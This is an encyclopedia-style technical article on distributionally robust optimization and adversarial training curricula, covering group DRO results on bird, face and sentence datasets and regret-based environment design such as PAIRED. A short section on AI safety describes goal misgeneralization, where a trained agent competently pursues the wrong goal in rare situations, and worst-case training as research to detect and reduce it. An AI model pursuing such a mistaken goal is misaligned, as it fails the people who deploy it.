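# Distributionally robust optimization and adversarial training curricula

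## Background: worst-case training on data and on environments

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a family of methods for making decisions, including the choice of a machine-learning model, when the probabilities are uncertain. Ordinary training seeks the model with the best average performance under one data distribution, while DRO seeks the model with the best worst-case performance over a chosen set of distributions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting in an environment, use a similar idea when they let a second algorithm, called an adversary, pick the training environments. The changing sequence of environments is an adversarial curriculum. The central formulas in the two fields are nearly the same, although the terminology differs.

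### Averages and worst cases

Most machine learning uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong a model is on one example. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the model with the smallest average loss over the training data. This is sensible if later data resemble the training data and it doesn't matter which examples the model gets wrong.

A model trained to minimize average loss can fail on rare kinds of example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe a case from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a widely used training set, words such as "never" and "nobody" are strongly correlated with contradiction because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences. A model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever such a word appears.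 Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples contain a negation word in a sentence that does follow from the other, so getting all of them wrong would lower average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

DRO changes the quantity that training minimizes. Write $\theta$ for the model, $\ell(\theta; z)$ for its loss on example $z$, and $\mathcal{Q}$ for the uncertainty set, the set of distributions from which the adversary may choose. The objective is

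$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

For a given model, the adversary picks the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ that maximizes the model's expected loss. The outer minimization then picks the model whose worst-case expected loss is lowest. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, DRO reduces to ERM.

ERM and group DRO can select different models from the same data. Suppose the data fall into two predefined groups, with 95% in group A and 5% in group B. Model 1 has a loss of 0.1 on A and 1.0 on B, so its average loss is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.145. Model 2 has losses of 0.2 and 0.3, for an average of 0.205. ERM selects model 1 because its average loss is lower. Group DRO, in which the uncertainty set is every mixture of the given groups, selects model 2 because its worst group loss is 0.3, compared with 1.0 for model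 1.

Group DRO can ignore intermediate mixtures because the expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, which never exceeds the largest of them. The adversary therefore does best by putting all the weight on the worst group, and the objective reduces to minimizing the largest group loss.

Which model is better depends on how common B will be and how much loss on B is acceptable. If B's share of future cases is $q$, model 1 has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.9$q$ and model 2 has 0.2 + 0.1$q$, so the two are equal at $q$ = 12.5%. Someone who is confident that B's share will stay below 12.5%, and who cares only about expected loss, should prefer model 1. Group DRO suits someone who cannot rule out a larger share, or who thinks a loss of 1.0 on B is unacceptable however small B is.

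### Choosing the uncertainty set

Group DRO requires someone to specify the groups. When nobody has, the usual approach is to use an uncertainty set containing every distribution within some distance of the training data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey that calls this set the "ambiguity set", covers many ways to measure that distance, two of which matter most here.

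A divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, and a divergence ball contains every distribution whose divergence from the training data is below a limit. In the restricted form that much of the literature uses, the adversary can only reweight examples that are already in the dataset. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work with the chi-square version. If example $i$ out of $N$ receives weight $q_i$, the weights must satisfy

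$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Nq_i - 1)^2 \le \rho.$$

Equal weights of $1/N$ make the left side zero, and a larger radius $\rho$ lets the adversary move further from them. If the radius is small enough that no weight falls to zero, the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the losses, so this kind of DRO penalizes uneven losses. In the two-group example, if all members of a group have the same loss, the standard deviation is about 0.196 for model 1 and 0.022 for model 2. Model 2 has the lower worst-case loss once $\rho$ passes roughly 0.06, the radius at which the adversary can raise B's share to 12.5%.

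Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, for example the worst 10%. Levy and colleagues write it as DRO with a cap on the weights, under which none of the $N$ examples may weigh more than $1/(\alpha N)$. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha$ = 10%, the cap is 1/100, so the adversary puts that weight on each of the 100 examples with the highest loss and zero on the rest. For model 1, the worst tenth of cases consists of all of B and an equal number from A, so its CVaR is 0.55. For model 2 it is 0.25. Setting $\alpha$ to 100% gives ERM, and setting it to $1/N$ gives the loss on the single worst example. CVaR doesn't require group labels, but without them the adversary can only choose examples by their loss.

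Wasserstein balls allow changes that reweighting cannot produce. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to piles of sand and ask how much work it takes to move one pile into the shape of the other. Within a limit on this work, the adversary can move probability to places where the dataset has no example, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels. This links DRO to adversarial training in the narrower sense, where engineers train a classifier on inputs with small changes designed to fool it.

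The right size for the uncertainty set depends on its purpose. If the set is meant to account for error in estimating one true distribution from a finite sample, its radius should shrink as data accumulate, and DRO then becomes the ordinary average-case problem. More data of the same kind do not help if the concern is that the mix of cases will change after training. But a set wide enough to cover every conceivable change may be too broad. Sagawa and colleagues warn that broad divergence balls can yield overly pessimistic models, tuned to distributions that will never occur. They instead use prior knowledge to build the set from groups.

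DRO is also harder to compute. ERM can use a small random batch of examples to get an estimate of its objective that is correct on average. A batch estimate of the worst-case loss is too low on average, because the batch may not contain the highest-loss examples. In the two-group data, about 60% of random batches of ten contain no member of B, so the loss on B can't be estimated from them, however they are reweighted. Levy and colleagues proved that for CVaR the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ for batches of size $n$, so a smaller fraction $\alpha$ requires larger batches. In their experiments with linear models on images, the shortfall was negligible at a batch size of ten, which suggests that the bound is conservative.

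### Levels, environment design and regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards, usually with later rewards given less weight. Because the agent's experience comes from the environments it acts in and not from a fixed dataset, choosing environments takes the place of choosing data.

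Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, start from an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Each setting of these free parameters gives a level, which is one fully specified environment. The developer has to describe only what may vary, which is much easier than saying how often each arrangement should occur. For a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin, the developer can easily say that the objects can lie anywhere, but would struggle to list every awkward pile.

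Domain randomization is a simple method that draws levels from a fixed distribution, often uniform, and trains the agent to do well on average over them. This makes it the counterpart of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Dennis and colleagues point out that randomly scattered blocks rarely form the long walls of a real maze. An agent can therefore do well on average over random layouts and still fail on a structured one.

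In unsupervised environment design (UED), an adversary or teacher keeps adapting the distribution of levels to the agent. Formally, the adversary or teacher is a rule that takes the agent's current policy and returns a distribution over settings of the environment's free parameters. "Unsupervised" means that no person designs the sequence of levels.

The rule needs a score, a number by which to rank levels. The most common choice is regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the return the agent gets:

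$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \lambda) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \lambda) - J(\pi, \lambda),$$

where $J(\pi, \lambda)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\lambda$. If the best policy for a maze would earn 0.9 and the agent earns 0.3, the regret is 0.6. A maze with no path to the goal has a regret of zero, since nobody could do better, and that is the main attraction of regret over the plain return. The definition carries over to supervised learning, where regret also goes by the name of excess risk. If models 1 and 2 were the only ones available, model 1 would have a regret of 0.7 on group B and none on A, while model 2 would have 0.1 on A and none on B.

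Regret is hard to use in practice because computing it requires the best possible policy for every level, which is roughly what training is meant to produce. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes exact regret as intractable in complex environments, so practical methods approximate it. The paper instead uses learnability, a score for tasks that an agent either passes or fails. If $p$ is the agent's success rate, learnability is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to about 0.01 at a success rate of 99%.

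The game between agent and adversary has stayed much the same as methods for generating levels have changed. In *COvolve* (2026), language models generate both the environments and the policies that must handle them, but the setting is still a two-player zero-sum game.

### One objective in two vocabularies

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, wrote UED in a form that makes the likeness to group DRO plain. Let $y$ be a distribution over a finite collection of levels, and let $s(\pi, \lambda)$ be the score of policy $\pi$ on level $\lambda$. Below it stands group DRO, with group weights $q$ and group losses $L_g$:

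$$\min_{\pi} \max_{y} \sum_{\lambda} y_\lambda\, s(\pi, \lambda)$$

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

| Worst-case training on data | Worst-case training on environments |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Policy of the agent |
| Group | Level |
| Group weights | Level distribution |
| Loss | Score (regret, negative return, learnability) |
| Reweighting data | Choosing environments |
| ERM | Domain randomization |

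The match is exact only for some scores. When the score is regret or negative return, the agent and adversary have opposite objectives, as the formula requires. This holds for regret because the best achievable return on a level does not depend on what the agent does, so an agent that maximizes its return on the chosen levels also minimizes its regret there. When the score is learnability, the adversary looks for levels the agent has partly mastered rather than those where it does worst, so the objectives are no longer opposite. Monette and colleagues leave this case out of their convergence proof.

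*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives the standard guarantee for regret-based UED. Under certain conditions on the rewards, if the agent and adversary reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own strategy alone, the agent can solve every solvable level. But Monette and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to reach this equilibrium when both sides are neural networks, as they are in some of the best-known methods.

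Even when worst-case training on data and on environments use the same formulas, they differ in practice in three ways that recur in the cases below. The first is the supply of new examples. If the two-group dataset has 1,000 examples and only 50 belong to group B, raising B's weight means showing the model the same 50 more often. A maze generator can keep producing new difficult mazes for as long as the training budget lasts.

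The choice between loss and regret also matters. Suppose the labels in B are so noisy that no available model can achieve a loss below 0.3. An adversary that ranks groups by loss will keep choosing B even after model 2 reaches that minimum, while one that ranks them by regret will switch to another group.

Sagawa and colleagues assume that every training example carries a group label, so someone must already have suspected the problem. CVaR and most forms of UED must identify hard cases by their scores alone, and a case can score high for reasons unrelated to neglect.

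### Wald and Savage

The decision rules behind worst-case training are older than machine learning. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1930s and 1940s, treated a statistician's problem as a game against nature. The statistician picks a procedure without knowing the true state of the world and, lacking a better assumption, acts as if nature would pick the state that does the most harm. Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, objected that this rule could be absurdly pessimistic. In some problems, a person who follows it will act the same way however much evidence comes in. Savage proposed measuring regret, the gap between each outcome and the best one achievable in the same state.

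Manski (2020), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, compares maximin, which picks the action with the highest minimum payoff, with minimax regret, which picks the action with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose one action pays 10 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, while another pays 1 in both. Maximin favors the second action because its minimum payoff is 1 rather than 0. Minimax regret favors the first because its regret is at most 1, while the second has a regret of 9 in the good state. Manski adds that no criterion is clearly best once plainly inferior actions are excluded.

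Dennis and colleagues connect these rules to environment design. Domain randomization follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely when nothing distinguishes them. An adversary that minimizes the agent's return follows Wald's rule, and one that maximizes the agent's regret follows Savage's rule.

The usual starting point for DRO is Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. According to Kuhn and colleagues, DRO later became a middle way between the older approaches of stochastic programming and robust optimization. Stochastic programming relies on a single distribution, while robust optimization uses no probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome, which can make it too conservative to be useful.

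### Rare situations and AI safety

Training shapes and tests an AI system's behavior only in the situations it includes. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) argue that as agents move into complex, open-ended settings, it is becoming infeasible to include everything they will meet. Including a situation may not be enough either, if it is rare. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a situation comes up in one training episode out of 10,000. An agent that fails completely there and is perfect everywhere else has an average return of 0.9999. Training is never exact, so it can easily leave a shortfall of 0.0001 uncorrected.

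A failure like that could be simple incompetence in an unusual situation. The more worrying possibility is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations after training in which the right and wrong goals looked alike. If the situations that distinguish the two goals are rare in training, an agent with the wrong goal scores almost as well on average as one with the right goal, so training on the average score barely favors either. Those situations may be common after deployment.

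One response is targeted coverage, which means deliberately giving more training to rare situations that matter. Developers can do this by hand when they know what to look for. Worst-case training could automate part of this, because the adversary selects situations where the agent does badly, however rare they were to begin with. This depends on two assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues make, namely that the revealing situations lie within the space of levels that training can reach, and that the reward signal is reliable in them. They acknowledge that the reward function itself may be wrong in such corner cases, and an adversary that found one would then train the agent on the wrong answer.

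## Bird photographs: minimizing the loss of the worst group

In the best-known test of group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds of either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model classifies each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a model that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images. Researchers call this link between background and bird type a spurious correlation, because it holds for most of the training data but has nothing to do with what makes a bird a waterbird.

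The Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training images in four groups, one for each combination of bird and background: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. These counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), whose table swaps land and water.

Sagawa and colleagues also used two other datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. Only 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so a model can do well by treating "male" as "not blond". The smallest of its four groups, blond men, has 1,387 photographs. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and negation words in them are correlated with the label "contradiction". Its six groups combine the three labels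 with the presence or absence of a negation word.

They fine-tuned a pretrained network for each task, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text. They judged the results by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

### The algorithm

The obvious procedure for group DRO is to find the worst group at every step and train on that group alone. An earlier algorithm worked this way, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Theirs moves the emphasis gradually. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to one, and repeats four steps:

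1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with the same chance for every group, and draw a training example $z$ from it.
2. Compute the loss on the example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{loss})$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the model with an ordinary gradient step, scaled by the group's weight.

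In symbols, steps 2 and 4 are

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \, e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta; z)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; z).$$

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with weights of 0.25 and the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.1. The algorithm draws an example from the small group, waterbirds on land, and the model's loss on it is 2.0. The group's weight rises to 0.25 × exp(0.2) = 0.305. Dividing by the new sum brings it to 0.289 and lowers each of the other weights to 0.237. This change is small, but if each group is drawn ten times, with a loss of 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on the rest, the weight of waterbirds on land reaches 0.69.

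The procedure's running time is within 5% of that of ordinary training. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the gap between the worst-group loss and its best possible value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex, but the algorithm worked well on them in practice.

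### When the network fits everything

The first experiments failed. Sagawa and colleagues trained their networks in the usual way, until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. The ERM models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst groups. On new CelebA photographs, ERM had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but both ERM and group DRO got only 41.1% of the worst group right.

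This follows from the algorithm. If the loss on an example is zero, step 2 multiplies the weight by exp(0) = 1 and step 4 multiplies the weight by a gradient of zero. Once every example has zero loss, the adversary's reweighting has no effect. The model already minimizes both the average and the worst-group training loss. Its mistakes are all on new examples, which neither objective measures.

The Waterbirds result doesn't quite fit this account. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9%, 17 points above ERM, although both models had perfect training accuracy. A model with perfect accuracy still has a little loss, because the loss also depends on its confidence, and group DRO's weights may have helped before training ended.

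Sagawa and colleagues fixed this in two ways, both of which stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. They strongly penalized large parameters by adding $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, raising $\lambda$ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. They also used early stopping, ending training after one pass through the data for Waterbirds (instead of 300) and CelebA (instead of 50), and after three passes for MultiNLI (instead of 20). The resulting worst-group test accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

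| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Regularization, the general name for such restraints, didn't help by itself. With ERM, it made accuracy on the worst group much lower on both image datasets. A restrained network can't fit every example, and errors on the rare groups raise the average loss least. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM got only 35.7% of the worst group right even in training. Group DRO got 97.5% right, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images. Under early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to three points. The penalty didn't help BERT on MultiNLI,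 where only early stopping worked.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) gave a theory of the failure in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. It covers any method that trains on a weighted average of the example losses, including methods like group DRO that change the weights during training. Their simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained with squared loss. Each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights affect how much of each input is added, but the total change is always a linear combination of the same inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels, so every weighting that drives the training loss to zero ends at the same model as ERM.

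They checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They then extended the result to very wide neural networks and to linear classifiers. The linear classifiers converge in direction to the boundary with the largest margin, regardless of the weights. A penalty changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit. For wide networks, if the penalized model's training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of ordinary ERM by on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

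This agrees well with what Sagawa and colleagues saw, but it doesn't prove that group DRO is useless, because the theorems assume linear or extremely wide models trained for a very long time without early stopping. A ResNet50 that has seen each image once is far from those conditions. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping lets these methods beat ERM on some easy tasks, but they doubt that it does so in real applications. They cite two large comparisons in which worst-case methods mostly failed to improve on ERM.

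In *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*, Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024) trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and found that group DRO helped the smallest group early on, but after ten passes through the data, the gap in test accuracy between the smallest and largest groups widened sharply.

### Memorizing 56 birds

A rare group is easy to memorize. The algorithm draws each group equally often, so each of the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land comes up about 62 times as often as each of the 3,498 photographs of landbirds on land. A large network can learn to recognize those 56 photographs by incidental details and still do poorly on new photographs of waterbirds in forests.

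Even the strong penalty didn't remove this effect. In the penalized group DRO model for Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured a gap of 15.4 percentage points between training and test accuracy in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 in the largest. Test losses therefore differ between groups even when training losses are equal, and an adversary that ranks groups by training loss will underestimate the test loss of the small ones.

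Their correction adds an estimate of the gap to each group's loss before the adversary compares them:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

Here $\hat{L}_g$ is the training loss of group $g$, $n_g is the number of training examples in it, and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. The square root comes from statistical bounds on overfitting, in which the gap between training and test loss shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $C = 2$, the added term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. If the small group has a training loss of 0.05 and the large one 0.25, their adjusted losses are 0.32 and 0.28, so the adversary emphasizes the small group even though the model already seems to fit it well. The same term would have no effect on ERM, since it would only add a constant to the average loss.

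The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting worst-group errors by more than a third, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the smallest group is 25 times larger and the penalty had already narrowed the gaps, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, to 87.8%.

$C$ can be set too high. At $C$ = 2 the four Waterbirds groups had about equal validation accuracy. At $C$ = 4 the small groups did better and landbirds on land, by far the most common group, did worse. The formula uses only a group's size, so it gives the same result for a small group that the model has memorized as for an equally small group that is easy. A group's loss also doesn't show how the examples within it differ, and Phan and colleagues point out that a few outliers or wrong labels can raise the loss of a whole group.

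### Fixed weights instead of an adversary

Importance weighting, a much older technique, needs no adversary. The developer chooses fixed weights before training, usually to make every group count equally. Whether this can replace group DRO depends on the shape of the loss.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses and under mild conditions, there is a fixed mixture of the groups for which the group DRO solution also minimizes the average loss. This is because, with convex losses, the game has the same value whether the model or the adversary moves first, so the adversary can commit to its best mixture in advance. But that mixture is hard to find beforehand because it depends on the solution, and weighting each group inversely to its size is only a guess at it.

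For non-convex losses, there may be no such mixture. Their counterexample has two equally common data points and a model with a single parameter between 0 and 1. The DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Any fixed weighting leads to one of two other models, both with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

For example, suppose the compromise model has a loss of 0.6 on both points, and each of the other two models has a loss of 0 on one point and 1.0 on the other. The compromise has a weighted loss of 0.6 whatever the weights. One of the points always carries at least half the weight, and the model that specializes in that point has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so a specialist always has a lower weighted loss than the compromise. Convexity would rule this out, because the model halfway between the two specialists would then have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point, and 0.6 could not be the best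 compromise.

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with a version of importance weighting that draws every group equally often. They searched over several penalties and stopping times for each method, so the figures differ a little from those above. These are worst-group test accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal weighting | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
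| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, equal weighting gets most of the benefit, and the remaining difference is not large compared with a sampling error of one to three points. The advantage of an adversary is clear on MultiNLI, where equal weighting did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Unlike fixed weights, group DRO can reduce its emphasis on a group once that group's loss has fallen.

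### Throwing data away

Idrissi and colleagues asked whether even simpler methods would work. The crudest, subsampling, cuts every group down to the size of the smallest before training begins. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images, 56 in each of the four groups. They compared subsampling with ERM, equal weighting of groups and group DRO on the same three datasets plus CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times.

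Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 80.5% for group DRO, 78.8% for subsampling, 78.4% for equal weighting and 73.5% for ERM. All of group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and no other method reached 70%. Without MultiNLI, the averages are 82.2% for subsampling and 81.3% for both group DRO and equal weighting. Subsampling also trained about seven times faster than group DRO.

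They attribute the MultiNLI result to the weakness of the shortcut. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word in the second sentence, so a model has to learn a good deal about language anyway. Subsampling discards 96% of the data to remove a correlation that affects 7% of it, whereas an adversary can make a milder correction.

Subsampling also kept its performance in long training. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 for equal weighting, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. This fits the theory of Zhai and colleagues, because subsampling changes the set of training inputs, and therefore the model that a perfect fit leads to, while reweighting leaves the set unchanged. Drawing new examples for the small group, where possible, would also change the set. The difference between reweighting and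 subsampling is smaller when training stops early. On CelebA, the best equally weighted model stopped after about three passes and had trained on only 44% of the majority examples, so it had in effect subsampled them.

Balancing by class, for instance using equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, requires no group labels but can lower worst-group accuracy. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that this happens on Waterbirds when the larger class is cut down, because the cut also removes landbirds on water. By the counts above, a random cut would leave about 56 of the 184. On CelebA and CivilComments, drawing the smaller class more often instead made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training, which the paper attributes to overfitting of the rare group within the smaller class.

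### Groups in the validation set

Perhaps the most surprising result in Idrissi and colleagues is that ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% in the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. Both teams chose among models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which are examples held back from training, but Idrissi and colleagues searched a much wider range of settings. ERM can therefore achieve a large part of the gain that seemed to come from group DRO, provided that someone uses worst-group accuracy to choose the settings and the stopping time.

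They then removed the group labels from the validation set and chose models by average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 15.6 for ERM. ERM with group labels only for validation averaged 73.5%, compared with 65.6% for group DRO with labels only for training. The labels therefore helped more in validation, which also needs far fewer of them.

The published results depend on the makeup of the validation set more than is apparent from the headline numbers. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a validation set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, unlike in the training set. They did this to compare methods fairly, and they warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training data.

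Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried that harder case. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and each small group had only eight training and two validation images. They applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut. On images of breast-cancer tissue, where the stain color indicated the hospital and therefore the likely diagnosis, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 53.9%. On blond hair, it rose from 38.2% to 39.4%. On smiling faces, where the shortcut was a watermark, it fell from 7.3% to 4.8%.

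If a group has only two validation images, its validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a poor basis for choosing a model. On two datasets, group DRO had higher accuracy, averaged over the groups, when Delzer and Bender replaced the true group labels with noisier automatic ones. They attribute this to unreliable model selection, not to a benefit from the noise. The most consistent method in their study generated new images, mostly in the small groups, instead of reweighting the few existing ones.

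Group DRO requires the developer to have a reasonable suspicion about where the model will fail, but it can still work when the groups are somewhat wrong. In a further CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender labels and gave group DRO a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, along with four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses. This made 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

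### Worst-group methods in 2025 and 2026

Group DRO is still a standard baseline. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists it at 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, both within one percentage point of its best results from 2019.

The strongest simple alternative is last-layer retraining, which trains a network by ERM, freezes everything except the final layer, and retrains that layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. *SAGE* (2026) reports that it beats group DRO on Waterbirds, 92.9% to 89.9%, and roughly matches it on CelebA, 88.3% to 88.9%. This suggests that an ERM network has usually learned what a waterbird looks like, but its final layer relies too much on the background. If so, adversarial training need not change the whole network.

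Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why the method can work even when nobody has balanced the groups. They found that retraining improved greatly on ERM when the held-out data had a better balance of groups than the training set, but not at all when it had the same imbalance. Their experiments didn't support the explanation they had expected, that fresh data removes a distortion that develops in the last layer late in training. The variants that seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly. These results make last-layer retraining look similar to the balancing methods of Idrissi and colleagues, though it needs fewer labels.

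Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, so a difference of a point or two near the top of these rankings may not mean much. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Group DRO, equal weighting and resampling were among the few methods that did consistently well across datasets. Group DRO had the best average over all the benchmarks, but resampling overtook it once Bell and colleagues dropped the benchmarks they judged invalid.

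One of those was MultiNLI, where Bell and colleagues found that a reweighted model predicted the worst group no better than an ERM model did. They conclude that the spurious correlation is not what makes the dataset hard. This makes group DRO's best result weaker evidence about shortcuts but not about worst groups, since group DRO aims to raise the worst group's accuracy whatever the reason for the failure.

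The problem persists with larger pretrained models. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) gives results for a simple classifier trained by ERM on top of CLIP, a model pretrained on a vast number of captioned images. With the larger of two CLIP models, average accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.6% and worst-group accuracy was 65.9%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.7% and 28.3%.

Large models may even be well suited to worst-case training. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), group DRO gave Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, lower group losses than ordinary fine-tuning did. A variant that limits the extra weight a group can receive produced group losses 34.4% lower on average than standard group DRO. These losses are on validation data, so the reductions don't simply reflect closer memorization of the training data.

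Reweighting whole groups also offers no protection against changes inside a group, because it can change the share of waterbirds on land but not which waterbirds are in that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing which species make up the smallest Waterbirds group between training and testing. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods. The paper's method held up better because its uncertainty set allows both the mixture of groups and the distribution within each group to shift.

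## Maze levels: an adversary that chooses training environments

A program can generate new maze levels indefinitely, so training isn't limited to a fixed dataset as it is with bird photographs. Much of the research on unsupervised environment design (UED) uses a small grid maze in which the agent sees only the squares near it and earns a reward when it reaches the goal. The free parameters are the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent's starting square. Researchers train the agent on generated mazes and then test it, without further training, on mazes that people designed.

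Group DRO keeps one weight for each of its four or six groups. A maze has far too many possible layouts to keep a weight for each, so a UED algorithm also has to find the levels that should get weight. Three widely used algorithms, PAIRED, robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL, differ mainly in how they search for these levels.

### PAIRED: a level generator and two agents

Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which trains a level generator and two agents together. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants. The antagonist is there to show what is achievable. Each round has four steps:

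1. The generator builds a level by placing the agent, then the goal, then the walls one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The generator and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

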